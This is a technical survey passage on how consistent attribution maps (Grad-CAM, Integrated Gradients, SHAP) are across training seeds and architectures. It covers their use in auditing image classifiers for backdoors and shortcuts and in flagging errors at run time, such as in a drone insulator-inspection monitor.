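Black and colleagues compared seed variation with the similarity between one network's maps of different images, a stricter baseline than random maps. On Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient maps of the same image from two networks had an average SSIM of 0.25, while maps of different images from one network had an SSIM of 0.50. By this measure, the maps depended more on the network than on the image. The five highest-scoring pixels showed the opposite pattern, overlapping by 26% for the same image and 0% for different images.

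On microscope images of colon tissue, the maps were much more consistent across networks. The SSIM between maps was 0.82 for the same image in two networks and 0.18 for different images in one network. The networks were about equally accurate on the two tasks, at 92 to 93%, so the difference in consistency could not be predicted from accuracy.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured how easily a simple classifier can tell two networks apart by their maps. They trained networks with the same architecture, changing the seed, the data order or the dropout rate. For each pair they collected maps of the same test images and fitted a logistic regression to identify which network had produced each map. If $M$ is its accuracy, the consistency of an architecture is

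$$C=1-\text{average of }2\,|M-0.5|$$

Consistency ranges from 1, when accuracy is at chance (0.5), to 0, when every map's source is identified correctly. In a sample of convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits with different seeds, the logistic regression identified the source of 97 to 98% of SHAP maps, for a consistency of about 0.05.

ResNet18 had a consistency of 0 on the digits. DenseNet-121, which Watson and colleagues trained to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, had a consistency of 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients. Its scores were similarly low whichever source of randomness they varied. Support vector machines, classifiers whose training has a single best solution, reached 0.94 on the digits. This supports Watson and colleagues' view that the randomness of network training causes most of the variation.

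Two networks can have low consistency even when their maps highlight the same objects. Suppose one network always gives a certain background pixel a score of 0.02 and another always gives it 0.03. A logistic regression can identify the network from this pixel every time, so consistency is 0, even if the maps are otherwise the same and have a correlation of nearly 1. An audit that flags any distinguishable difference from the reference maps would flag almost every normal network.

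### Why Grad-CAM looked so stable in another study

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, report much higher agreement between seeds. They trained networks to predict how authentic people would find 1,367 AI-generated images. Each network had a backbone pretrained on other images and a small head that turned the backbone's features into a rating. For each of six architectures, they froze the backbone and trained ten heads, varying the seed and the split of images into training, validation and test sets.

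Between models with the same architecture but different random seeds, Grad-CAM maps of the same image had an average correlation of 0.99 for four of the six architectures, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. The brightest areas overlapped less. For DenseNet161, the intersection of the top 5% of pixels in two maps was 41% of their union, so each set shared about 58% of its pixels with the other, compared with 5% for two random sets.

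The frozen backbone explains much of the agreement. A Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of feature maps, and a new head changes only the weights. In the worked example at the start, the two feature maps had weights of 0.5 and −1. If another head gave them weights of 0.6 and −0.8, the finished map would be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.6\,A^1-0.8\,A^2\big)=\begin{pmatrix}2.4&0\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the original map multiplied by 1.2, so the two have a correlation of 1. Full training would replace $A^1$ and $A^2$ themselves. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that their result shows the stability of the head, not the architecture.

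Both their study and that of Woerl and colleagues used VGG19, which allows a rough comparison. With a frozen backbone, its Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.99. After full training, the signal-to-noise ratio of 1.37 implies a cosine similarity of about 0.65. The tasks and measures differ, but the maps were less similar after full training, as expected.

The studies also differ in their maps and measures, so their figures do not form a single scale:

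| Study | What differed between the networks | Maps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Seed, data order or dropout rate | SHAP, Integrated Gradients | Consistency of 0 to 0.33 for single networks |
| Apicella and colleagues | One source of randomness, or all three | Four methods, without Grad-CAM | Sources differ little in top-k overlap on images |
| Black and colleagues | Seed | Plain gradients | SSIM of 0.25 on clothing, 0.82 on tissue |
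| Woerl and colleagues | Initialization and data order | Last-layer Grad-CAM | Signal-to-noise ratio of 1.4 to 3.2 on Imagenette |
| Re Depaolini and Hasson | Seed and data split, for the head only | Grad-CAM | Correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 |

Taken together, they suggest that last-layer Grad-CAM varies less between seeds than pixel-level methods do, but considerably more than the figure of 0.99 implies.

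### Changing the architecture

Agreement across architectures was weak. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps from each architecture and compared the averages. The correlations were moderate at best for Grad-CAM. They were close to zero for a method that masks small squares of the image, except between the two VGG networks, where the correlation was 0.35.

Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences in what the networks had learned. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were closely related, so a network could predict authenticity by tracking quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the effect of quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while those of the other architectures still had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. An auditor who used VGG networks as references for a ResNet might therefore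 detect a real difference in the evidence the networks use, even though nothing is wrong with the ResNet.

The choice of layer can make Grad-CAM maps differ for reasons unrelated to evidence. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared each network's maps for its two most probable classes. On DenseNet-201, the top 5% of pixels for the two classes mostly differed when Grad-CAM used the last convolutional layer, but the test no longer showed this difference when Grad-CAM used the normalization layer just after it. That convolutional layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the classifier, so "the last convolutional layer" means something quite different in DenseNet than in VGG.

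Williamson and colleagues also retrained DenseNet-201 with five seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For every seed and every method, the two classes' maps had a median overlap significantly below 50%, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The separation between classes is therefore stable across seeds, but Williamson and colleagues compared maps only within each network, so the result doesn't show that different networks place each class in the same location. A monitor may be able to use a stable property like this separation even if the maps change with every retraining.

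### Estimating the spread

The reference models should be trained as similarly to the candidate as possible, with all sources of randomness varied at once. If the candidate's developer fine-tuned every layer of a pretrained network, the references should start from the same pretrained weights and have every layer fine-tuned too. References with a frozen backbone would make the spread look too small. For example, if their maps were 0.05 apart on average and those of fully fine-tuned networks were 0.20 apart, a normal candidate could score 4 instead of 1. Varying one source of randomness at a time helps find the cause of instability, but it can leave out variation that the candidate has.

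Any random numbers in the attribution method itself should be the same for every network, because their effect on the maps can depend on how the network was trained. *SAM* tested this by running Meaningful Perturbation with five seeds. This method starts from a random mask and searches for one that hides the decisive part of the image. The maps changed less across seeds for robustly trained classifiers than for ordinary ones.

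The number of networks determines how well the auditor knows the spread. For scores that follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$:

| Networks | Typical error in the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 7% |

If the standard deviation estimated from five networks is 35% too low, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gives about 14%. Five seeds are enough to reject a method whose maps barely agree, but about 20 is a sensible minimum for setting a threshold, which is more than the 12 reference networks Denain and Steinhardt used. Apicella and colleagues chose pools of 100 after resampling their networks to check how stable one of their estimates was, and they warn that other tasks or measures may need more.

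Comparing more images or more pairs of networks does not replace training more networks. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but one unusual network affects nine of them. To estimate the error accurately, the auditor should average over images to give each network one score, then resample whole networks.

The auditor should also record the spread for each image, because seed variation is uneven. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, the correlations for DenseNet161 had a standard deviation of 0.20 across images. A fault can go unnoticed on an image where the references disagree, so the auditor may want to exclude such images. The auditor must decide this before the candidate's maps are available and should use separate networks to set the final threshold. Otherwise, the remaining images will look steadier than they are.

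### What to recalibrate

Retraining can change a network's maps even when accuracy stays the same and the data barely changes, so the owner of a monitor has to recompute the stored maps and reset the threshold afterward. When Black and colleagues removed a single training image from Fashion-MNIST, the SSIM between the old and new networks' maps averaged only 0.62.

The owner can reuse the old calibration images as long as none of them were in the new training set. Otherwise, the network may be unusually confident on them, and their maps would no longer represent those of new normal images. The owner should also repeat the test on known faults, because the retrained network may respond less strongly to them.

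A change of architecture requires more work:

| Part of the detector | Same architecture, retrained | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Stored normal maps and threshold | Recompute | Recompute |
| Detection rate on known faults | Measure again | Measure again |
| Layer and other method settings | Keep | Choose again |
| Randomization and input-noise tests | Check on a few images | Repeat in full |
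| Reference models for an audit | Keep if the training procedure is unchanged | Train a new set |

### Averaging maps over several networks

Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks reduces seed noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$. With 30 networks, the signal-to-noise ratio of plain gradients on ResNet18 would rise from 0.59 to about 3.2. The average maps from two separate sets of 30 networks would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91, compared with 0.26 for the maps of two single networks. Black and colleagues also found that agreement rose steadily with the number of networks averaged.

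An ensemble can make maps only slightly more consistent when it has few networks or the consistency measure is sensitive. Watson and colleagues found a consistency of 0.34 for an ensemble of three DenseNets, compared with 0.33 for a single one. An ensemble of ten ResNets on handwritten digits reached 0.22, up from 0 for a single ResNet18.

An average map can hide what one network does. Suppose nine networks recognise horses by the animal, and a tenth uses the copyright tag. If the tag scores 0.9 in the tenth network's map and 0 in the others, it scores only 0.09 in the average. Someone who deployed the tenth network would see almost no sign of the shortcut in the average map. If five networks used the horse and five used the tag, the average would highlight both, even though no network used both. Apicella and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation with the average,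 or how often each pixel is among the most important.

In an audit, only the reference maps can be averaged, since there is just one candidate. With squared Euclidean distance, this has no effect on which candidates score highest. If $z$ is the candidate's map, $z_i$ are the reference maps and $\bar z$ is their average, then

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|z-z_i\|^2=\|z-\bar z\|^2+\frac1n\sum_i\|z_i-\bar z\|^2$$

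The last term is the same for every candidate. Comparing a candidate with the average saves time, but it detects no more faults than comparing it with each reference.

The standard deviation at each pixel could help more. Suppose the references give a printed tag an average score of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the horse's head 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A candidate that gives them 0.10 and 0.30 differs more from the average at the head, but its score there is only 1.5 standard deviations below average, while its score for the tag is 8 above. With few references, some of the thousands of pixels will have extreme values by chance, so the auditor should calculate the same measure for normal networks outside the reference set.

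An owner can avoid the mismatch between the average map and the deployed model by deploying the whole ensemble. If the system averages the networks' class scores, the gradient of its score is exactly the average of their gradients, and the same holds for Integrated Gradients with a shared baseline. This equality does not hold for Grad-CAM, which applies a ReLU to each network's map, or for saliency maps that take absolute values before averaging.

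Black and colleagues propose an ensemble that votes and abstains when the leading class has no statistically significant majority. With ten networks, it abstained on 5.9% of Fashion-MNIST images, and no two such ensembles gave conflicting predictions on any test image. With five networks and a 5% significance level, it always abstained, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. Ensembles also take a lot of computation. Re Depaolini and Hasson combined 60 networks and predicted people's ratings better than any single network did, but computing a masking map for one image took several hours.

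## Comparing a whole model with normal reference models

In a whole-model audit, a candidate model looks suspicious only if its maps differ from those of normal models by more than a change of random seed would cause. In 2022, Denain and Steinhardt tested how well this comparison works on 24 models with known faults.

### Twenty-four faulty models

All the models were versions of ResNet-50. The 12 reference models were trained on ImageNet with identical settings but different seeds. Ten of the faulty models had stark faults, most of which lowered accuracy on ordinary validation images. Three of these were trained on images with added random noise (randomized smoothing), six were adversarially trained, and one was trained on repainted pictures that preserve an object's shape but not its texture. The other 14 had subtle faults, which usually left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Six had backdoors,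 four were trained on pictures with a printed class number, three were trained without one of the classes, and one was trained on pictures with all faces blurred.

Denain and Steinhardt averaged each model's anomaly score, based on LPIPS distances, over 50 random ImageNet images. The table gives the number of models they caught, meaning those that scored above all 12 references:

| Fault | Models | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
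|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Repainted pictures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Printed class number | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM caught nine of the ten stark faults but only four of the 14 subtle ones. Some of these catches could be luck. If four normal models were tested, one of them would have the highest score among all 16 models 25% of the time (4/16), causing a false alarm. Grad-CAM's single catch among the printed-number models is therefore very weak evidence that it can detect this fault. Integrated Gradients' single catch among the backdoored models is also very weak evidence, because six normal models would produce a false alarm 33% of the time. Three catches among six models would happen by luck only about 2% of the time,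 and four among four about once in 1,800 trials.

The high success rate on stark faults is also hard to interpret. Denain and Steinhardt trained the models with subtle faults using the same settings as the reference models, but they took those with stark faults from earlier projects with somewhat different settings. Integrated Gradients flagged even the model with the weakest adversarial training, which Grad-CAM missed. That model was trained on batches of 512 images, compared with 300 for the reference models, so Integrated Gradients may have flagged it because of this ordinary difference in training.

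The maps missed all three models with a missing class, which a list of accuracies by class would have exposed immediately.

### Finding the images that set off a fault

In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the anomaly score singles out the images on which a fault acts. For each model with a subtle fault, they scored 40 ordinary images and 40 that set off the fault, then calculated the AUROC:

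| Images that set off the fault | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the backdoor trigger | 0.95–0.99 | 0.94–0.99 | 1.00 |
| With a printed class number | 0.53–0.55 | 0.42–0.85 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Harmonica pictures with faces | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| From the missing class | 0.58–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.43–0.69 |

Grad-CAM singled out triggered images for all six backdoored models, including the three it had missed in the first test. It could miss them because the first test used clean images. Suppose the references' average scores range from 0.97 to 1.03, and a backdoored model scores 1.00 on clean images and 1.40 on triggered ones. If one of the 50 audit images contained the trigger, the model's average would rise only to 1.008. The average would exceed the references' range only if at least four images contained the trigger.

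The backdoored model's prediction on a triggered image depends on the trigger, so its map highlights the trigger while the reference maps highlight the object. Different labels alone would not have produced such a high AUROC. A model that has never seen a backpack always mislabels backpacks, so its map and the reference maps are usually computed for different classes. Yet Grad-CAM's AUROC on those images was only 0.59, probably because all the maps still highlighted the backpack. An auditor with the triggered images could also have found the backdoor without maps, by comparing the models' predicted labels.

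Printed numbers were harder for Grad-CAM. They probably changed few of the labels, and each number covers only a small part of the picture, which the last layer of ResNet-50 divides into 7 by 7 cells. Integrated Gradients, which scores single pixels, did much better on three of the four models, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85. Its AUROC was only 0.42 on the fourth model, which was trained with a number in every picture, a result Denain and Steinhardt found surprising. One possible reason is that the AUROC compares images within a single model, and a model trained this way may also produce unusual maps when the number is missing. That would leave little difference between the two sets of images.

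A method can also detect a faulty model without identifying the images that set off the fault. Caricatures are synthetic images that show what a layer responds to in a photograph. They detected all six backdoored models in the first test, but caricatures from most layers were little better than chance at distinguishing images with the trigger from ordinary ones.

### Easy tests and missing references

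Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so they treat failure as strong evidence against a method and success as only weak evidence for it. Their reference models differed only in random seed, which kept the normal variation between them low. For half of their backdoors, they poisoned 30 to 50% of the training images, which should make those backdoors easier to detect than a careful attacker's. In the second test, they supplied the images that set off the fault, whereas a real auditor would have to guess what those images look like.

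The first test was demanding in one respect, because it averaged scores over random images, which can hide a strong signal in a few of them. An auditor can also look at the highest-scoring images or choose images that contain likely cues.

An auditor may not have any reference models. Denain and Steinhardt point out that a large new model can differ from every older one without having a harmful fault. They suggest specifying how the model should behave instead of comparing it with others. Even when an auditor can train normal models on trusted data, the owner might do better to use one of those instead of the suspect model. The comparison is more useful when the suspect model offers something the references lack, such as a larger training set, but its maps may then differ for harmless reasons.

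### When people judge the maps

A person looking at maps may be able to spot a shortcut without any reference models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people notice such faults. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs on images where every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network also classified the empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. The maps from all 15 methods they tried closely resembled a target map based on the background alone, with a mean SSIM of 0.78 to 0.98.

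They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of animal pictures. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and the maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend each model for sale. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most testers noticed that the background-reliant model's maps marked the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it.

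The testers rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly because those models predicted the wrong breeds. One of them had learned from mislabelled pictures. In the experiment with birds and dogs, a network given the right label for a training picture and one given the wrong label produced similar maps for that picture (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99), so the maps would have been little help in finding the error.

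Adebayo and colleagues also passed pictures of clothing through a network trained on handwritten digits. Its plain gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 with those of a clothing classifier, but a rank correlation of 0.001. A program that compares rankings could detect a difference that a person would miss. However, Adebayo and colleagues did not compare two clothing classifiers trained with different seeds, so plain gradient maps from two normal models might also have a correlation near zero.

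### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The background experiment used images that contained the shortcut, but an auditor who doesn't suspect a shortcut may have only images without it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog pictures. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

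To confirm that a model used the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these predictions changed to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue. The table gives the mean SSIM for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
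|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the maps can reveal a known, visible shortcut. In the second row, the auditor has only untagged images, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal the shortcut in this case. The high value for guided backpropagation supports this conclusion. The values for the other methods are low enough to suggest a difference between the models, but there is no baseline to compare them with. Black and colleagues found an average SSIM of only 0.25 between the gradient maps of normal networks on clothing pictures, so 0.37 could easily be due to seed variation.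 Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score provides such a baseline.

The third row shows the risk of a false alarm. A normal model's maps also marked the tag, even though the tag hardly affected its predictions. On the dog pictures, the normal model's gradient maps resembled the tag-only map more closely than the shortcut model's did (0.76 versus 0.71). A bright tag in a map therefore does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the images contained it.

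Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told only some participants about possible shortcuts. The median recommendation for a shortcut model was 3 out of 5 in both groups with SmoothGrad maps, compared with 4 with no explanation. The maps made people slightly more cautious, but neither group clearly rejected the model. Among informed participants, only those who used TCAV, a method that measures a model's reliance on concepts chosen by the user, rejected it, with a median of 2.

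A program may find information in the maps that people overlook. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 normal networks and 100 shortcut networks for each of three cues: a corner square, a stripe and random noise. They then trained a classifier to decide from a single explanation whether the network was normal, and tested it on networks it had not seen. With Integrated Gradients maps, it was right 72 to 83% of the time on simple two-dimensional shapes and 99 to 100% of the time on rendered three-dimensional scenes. On those scenes, it was right at least 98% of the time even for images from unrelated classes that did not contain the cue, although their maps showed no sign that a person could recognise.

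Cardozo and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the SSIM comparisons. They constructed ideal maps in which a shortcut model marks the stripe, or where it would be, and a normal model marks the object. On untagged images, the SSIM between the two models' maps was 0.991, compared with 0.996 for maps of pure noise. SSIM therefore barely distinguished the ideal maps from noise.

But the classifier learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut as the test networks, and an auditor would not have such examples. The shortcut was unknown only to a person looking at the maps. The experiment shows that the maps contain information about the shortcut, but not that a detector could recognise a new kind of shortcut.

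### Pooling the maps of many images

A pattern that is hard to see in one map may become clear over hundreds. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a simple classifier that learned to associate a white square in one corner with the class "automobile". On images without the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain saliency. A normal model's maps rarely peaked there. The Grad-CAM map marked where the model would respond to a square. An auditor who counted the peaks in each part of the picture could notice the corner without knowing about the square.

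This works only if the cue stays in the same place. Segment Attribution Tables, which Hinns and Martens (2025) present in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, remove that restriction by pooling over named parts of the picture, such as "eyes" or "watermark". A segmentation model finds the pixels $M_i$ that belong to part $i$, and the table records their mean attribution,

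$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{p\in M_i}A_p$$

where $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ and $|M_i|$ is the number of pixels in the part. The auditor then ranks the parts within each image and averages over the images.

Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. When at least 15% of the zebra pictures had a watermark, the watermark's average rank clearly revealed the shortcut. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. They compared networks trained with different shares of watermarks on the same test pictures, so the watermark's visibility alone cannot explain its rise in rank. However, they had included "watermark" in the list of parts for the segmentation model to find, so an auditor who does not think of watermarks could miss the shortcut.

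The way an auditor averages attributions can also hide rare faults. Suppose a watermark appears in 5 of 100 images with a mean attribution of 0.90, and eyes appear in 95 with a mean of 0.30. If the auditor averages each part only over the images that contain it, the watermark scores 0.90 and the eyes 0.30. If missing parts count as zero, the watermark drops to 0.045, well below the eyes at 0.285. The first method keeps the rare cue visible, but its average may rest on very few images.

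*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for checking whether a model uses evidence related to a particular attribute, such as a patient's sex. It requires two more models, one trained on the same task with data balanced by sex and the other trained to predict sex. For each of the three models, the auditor divides the maps into regions, ranks the regions within each image and takes each region's median rank over all images. This gives one ranking per model.

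If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the rankings of the audited model $A$ and the attribute model $B$, and $C$ is the balanced model, the partial correlation is

$$r_{AB\cdot C}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation measures the agreement between $A$ and $B$ that the balanced model, $C$, does not explain. With $r_{AB}=0.8$, $r_{AC}=0.6$ and $r_{BC}=0.5$, it is 0.5/0.69 = 0.72. If $r_{AB}$ were 0.3, it would be zero, because $C$ would account for all the agreement.

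Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR with Grad-CAM on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. They trained the audited models on data in which a person's sex nearly determined the label, and found partial correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. The correlations changed little when they repeated the training on faces with several seeds. The partial correlations fell as they made the training data more balanced, so the measure responded to the strength of the shortcut.

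Pooling is this stable because ranking removes differences in scale, and averaging within regions and taking medians over images reduce noise. The correlations may still be less certain than they look. Achara and colleagues tested their significance by shuffling the regions, which treats them as independent. Neighbouring regions are not independent, because ResNet-50's last layer has only 49 cells and software stretches these over more than 49 regions.

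OSCAR also needs a label for the attribute, and an auditor who has those labels can compare accuracy between groups directly. On the face pictures, the audited ResNet-50's accuracy in its worst group was 21%. The maps add information about where the shortcut lies. To test this, Achara and colleagues weakened the features in regions linked to the shortcut and strengthened those in regions linked to the task. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 75%, but it stayed at 21% on average when they shuffled the regions. On chest X-rays, the same procedure raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30%, and it slightly lowered another architecture's.

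OSCAR assumes that the images are roughly aligned and that the shortcut affects most of them. If a region ranks first in the 20% of images that have a tag and fortieth in the rest, its median rank is 40, which doesn't show the tag's effect. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore make the comparison for each image separately and group results with similar patterns. They tested this on five datasets with a convolutional network and a vision transformer, training four models of each.

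In one group of face pictures, the transformer misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. The method also ranked new images by risk, and the riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors. An auditor can thus use the groups to find images to check more closely. The evidence that the marked regions cause the errors is weaker. When Achara and colleagues covered the regions linked to the shortcut, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank for some models and grew for others.

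### Larger audits for backdoors

TrojAI, a US government research programme, has tested detectors on large collections of models with planted backdoors, or trojans. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) describes a detector that uses attributions to find neurons linked to the trigger. In TrojAI's second round, its AUROC was 0.83 for polygon triggers, which occupy one place, and 0.65 for image filters, which change the whole picture. The blurred background in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues and the random noise in the two-dimensional shapes of Cardozo and colleagues were also harder to detect. Maps seem to reveal faults better when the cue has a definite location.

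*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a detector trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their attributions. Its AUROC reached 0.99 in a round on models that detect malware in PDF files. These models do not classify photographs, so the result is weak evidence about Grad-CAM. The report also warns that the approach may not suit object detection or image segmentation, where triggers usually leave no clear anomaly in the attributions.

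### Carrying out an audit

An auditor should start with checks that need no maps, such as accuracy by class and by group. These can reveal missing classes and some shortcuts, and show which faults remain to be found. The auditor should then commit to a method, settings and distance measure before training at least 19 reference models, plus a few more normal models to check the false alarm rate.

The images should include a random sample, plus pairs with and without plausible cues such as tags, watermarks, stickers and unusual backgrounds. For each pair, the auditor can compare how much the cue changes the candidate's map with how much it changes the reference maps. This reduces false alarms from cues that stand out in every model's map.

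Before scoring the candidate, the auditor needs to test the detector on models with planted faults, which Denain and Steinhardt call "counterauditing". A colleague trains models with the kinds of fault that matter, mixes them with normal models and doesn't tell the auditor which are which. The faults should vary in strength, because a detector may notice a fault when a tag appears in half of the training pictures but miss it when the tag appears in only 10%. A small number of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. An auditor who catches three out of three can be 95% confident only that the rate is above 37%. With ten out of ten, that limit rises to 74%, and with 20 out of 20, to 86%.

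The auditor then scores the candidate model and examines the average score, the most unusual images, and the results pooled by region and by group. If the maps suggest a possible cue, the auditor adds it to other images, removes it where it occurs, and counts how many predictions change. This test is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the maps are.

An audit's results on planted faults indicate how much reassurance a clean result gives. Suppose 10% of candidate models have a subtle fault, and the audit performs as Grad-CAM did in Denain and Steinhardt's first test, catching 4 of 14 such models with a false alarm rate of 1 in 13. An alarm then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 29%, while a clean result lowers it only to 8%.

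## Flagging errors and unfamiliar images at run time

A run-time monitor could use an attribution map as evidence, but it could instead use signals that the network already produces. The one that requires the least computation is softmax confidence, the probability that the network gives to its predicted class. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes it as the simplest way to detect failures, but notes that networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar images.

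The energy score corrects part of this problem. It adds up the exponentials of the class scores and takes the logarithm. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the same confidence, 0.98, as scores of 15, 11 and 10. The energy score is 5.0 for the first set and 15.0 for the second. If familiar images usually have an energy score of about 15, an image with a score of 5 stands out despite its high confidence.

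Hidden activations are another signal that takes little computation. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) presents a monitor that builds a reference pattern of hidden activations for each class from training images that the network classified correctly and confidently. It scores a new image by how well the image's activations match the reference pattern. Most of the computation happens once, before deployment. A gradient-based map requires a backward pass for every image, so it is worth computing only if it catches faults that these signals miss.

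### A monitor for insulator photographs

Floreale and colleagues built their monitor for drone photographs of 13,336 healthy insulator shells, 2,564 with flashover damage and 1,204 broken ones. They trained two classifiers, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3 Small, on 70% of the photographs. Both were about 91% accurate, but 13 to 23% of their "broken" and "flashover" predictions were wrong.

For each new photograph, the classifier predicts a class, and Grad-CAM computes a map for that class from the last convolutional layer. A second network converts the map into a point with ten coordinates. The monitor measures the distance from this point to a centre around which the maps of correct predictions cluster, and flags the photograph if the distance reaches a threshold. Each class has a separate network for converting its maps, because maps for different classes often form separate clusters.

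The second network uses Deep SAD, a method of anomaly detection that learns from many mostly normal examples and a few known anomalies. Let $y$ be a map, $\varphi(y)$ its point, $c$ the centre and $T$ the number of training maps. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\frac1T\left(\sum_{\text{correct}}\|\varphi(y)-c\|^2+\eta\sum_{\text{wrong}}\frac{1}{\|\varphi(y)-c\|^2}\right)$$

The first sum pulls the maps of correct predictions towards the centre, and the second pushes the maps of errors away from it. With $\eta=10$, a map at a distance of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total if the prediction was correct and 40 if it was wrong. At a distance of 2, it adds 4 if the prediction was correct and 2.5 if it was wrong. Floreale and colleagues do not label the correct predictions as normal, since some of them may depend on a shortcut.

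They set the threshold on validation images by maximizing a score that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\frac{PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

They chose $\beta=0.1$, which puts nearly all the weight on precision and so limits the number of photographs that people have to review.

### Forty-nine photographs

One of their five test folds contained 49 photographs that EfficientNet had labelled "flashover". It was right about 33 of them and wrong about 16. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 or 1 gives recall more weight and lowers the threshold:

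| Threshold | Errors caught (of 16) | False alarms (of 33) | Precision | Accuracy after perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 ($\beta=0.1$) | 3 | 0 | 100% | 73% |
| 1.1 ($\beta=0.5$) | 4 | 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 0.2 ($\beta=1$) | 10 | 10 | 50% | 88% |

Without review, accuracy on these photographs was 67%. The distance clearly contains some information about errors. Three photographs picked at random would all be errors only 3% of the time, and 20 picked at random would include 6.5 errors on average, compared with 10 among the 20 flagged at the lowest threshold. But 35 of the 49 maps lay within 0.4 of the centre, and seven of those were for misclassified photographs. One of the seven showed a healthy shell with a stain that resembled flashover damage. Its map highlighted the stain and so looked like a normal flashover map.

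This fold also included the shell whose map highlighted its printed ID tag. Its map lay far from the centre, but EfficientNet had labelled the shell correctly, and the monitor flagged no correct predictions at 1.9, the threshold that Floreale and colleagues chose. The monitor would therefore have missed this example of a shortcut. At 1.1 it flagged one correct prediction, which may have been this shell or another whose map covered almost the whole picture. An operator who wants to find shortcuts needs a lower threshold and will have more predictions to review.

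### Results over all five folds

The table gives the average and standard deviation over the five folds:

| Classifier and predicted class | Share reviewed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, flashover | 19% ± 21 | 0.48 ± 0.37 | 0.33 ± 0.35 | 0.37 ± 0.24 |
| EfficientNet, broken | 11% ± 8 | 0.56 ± 0.25 | 0.24 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.21 |
| MobileNet, flashover | 15% ± 11 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.50 ± 0.19 |
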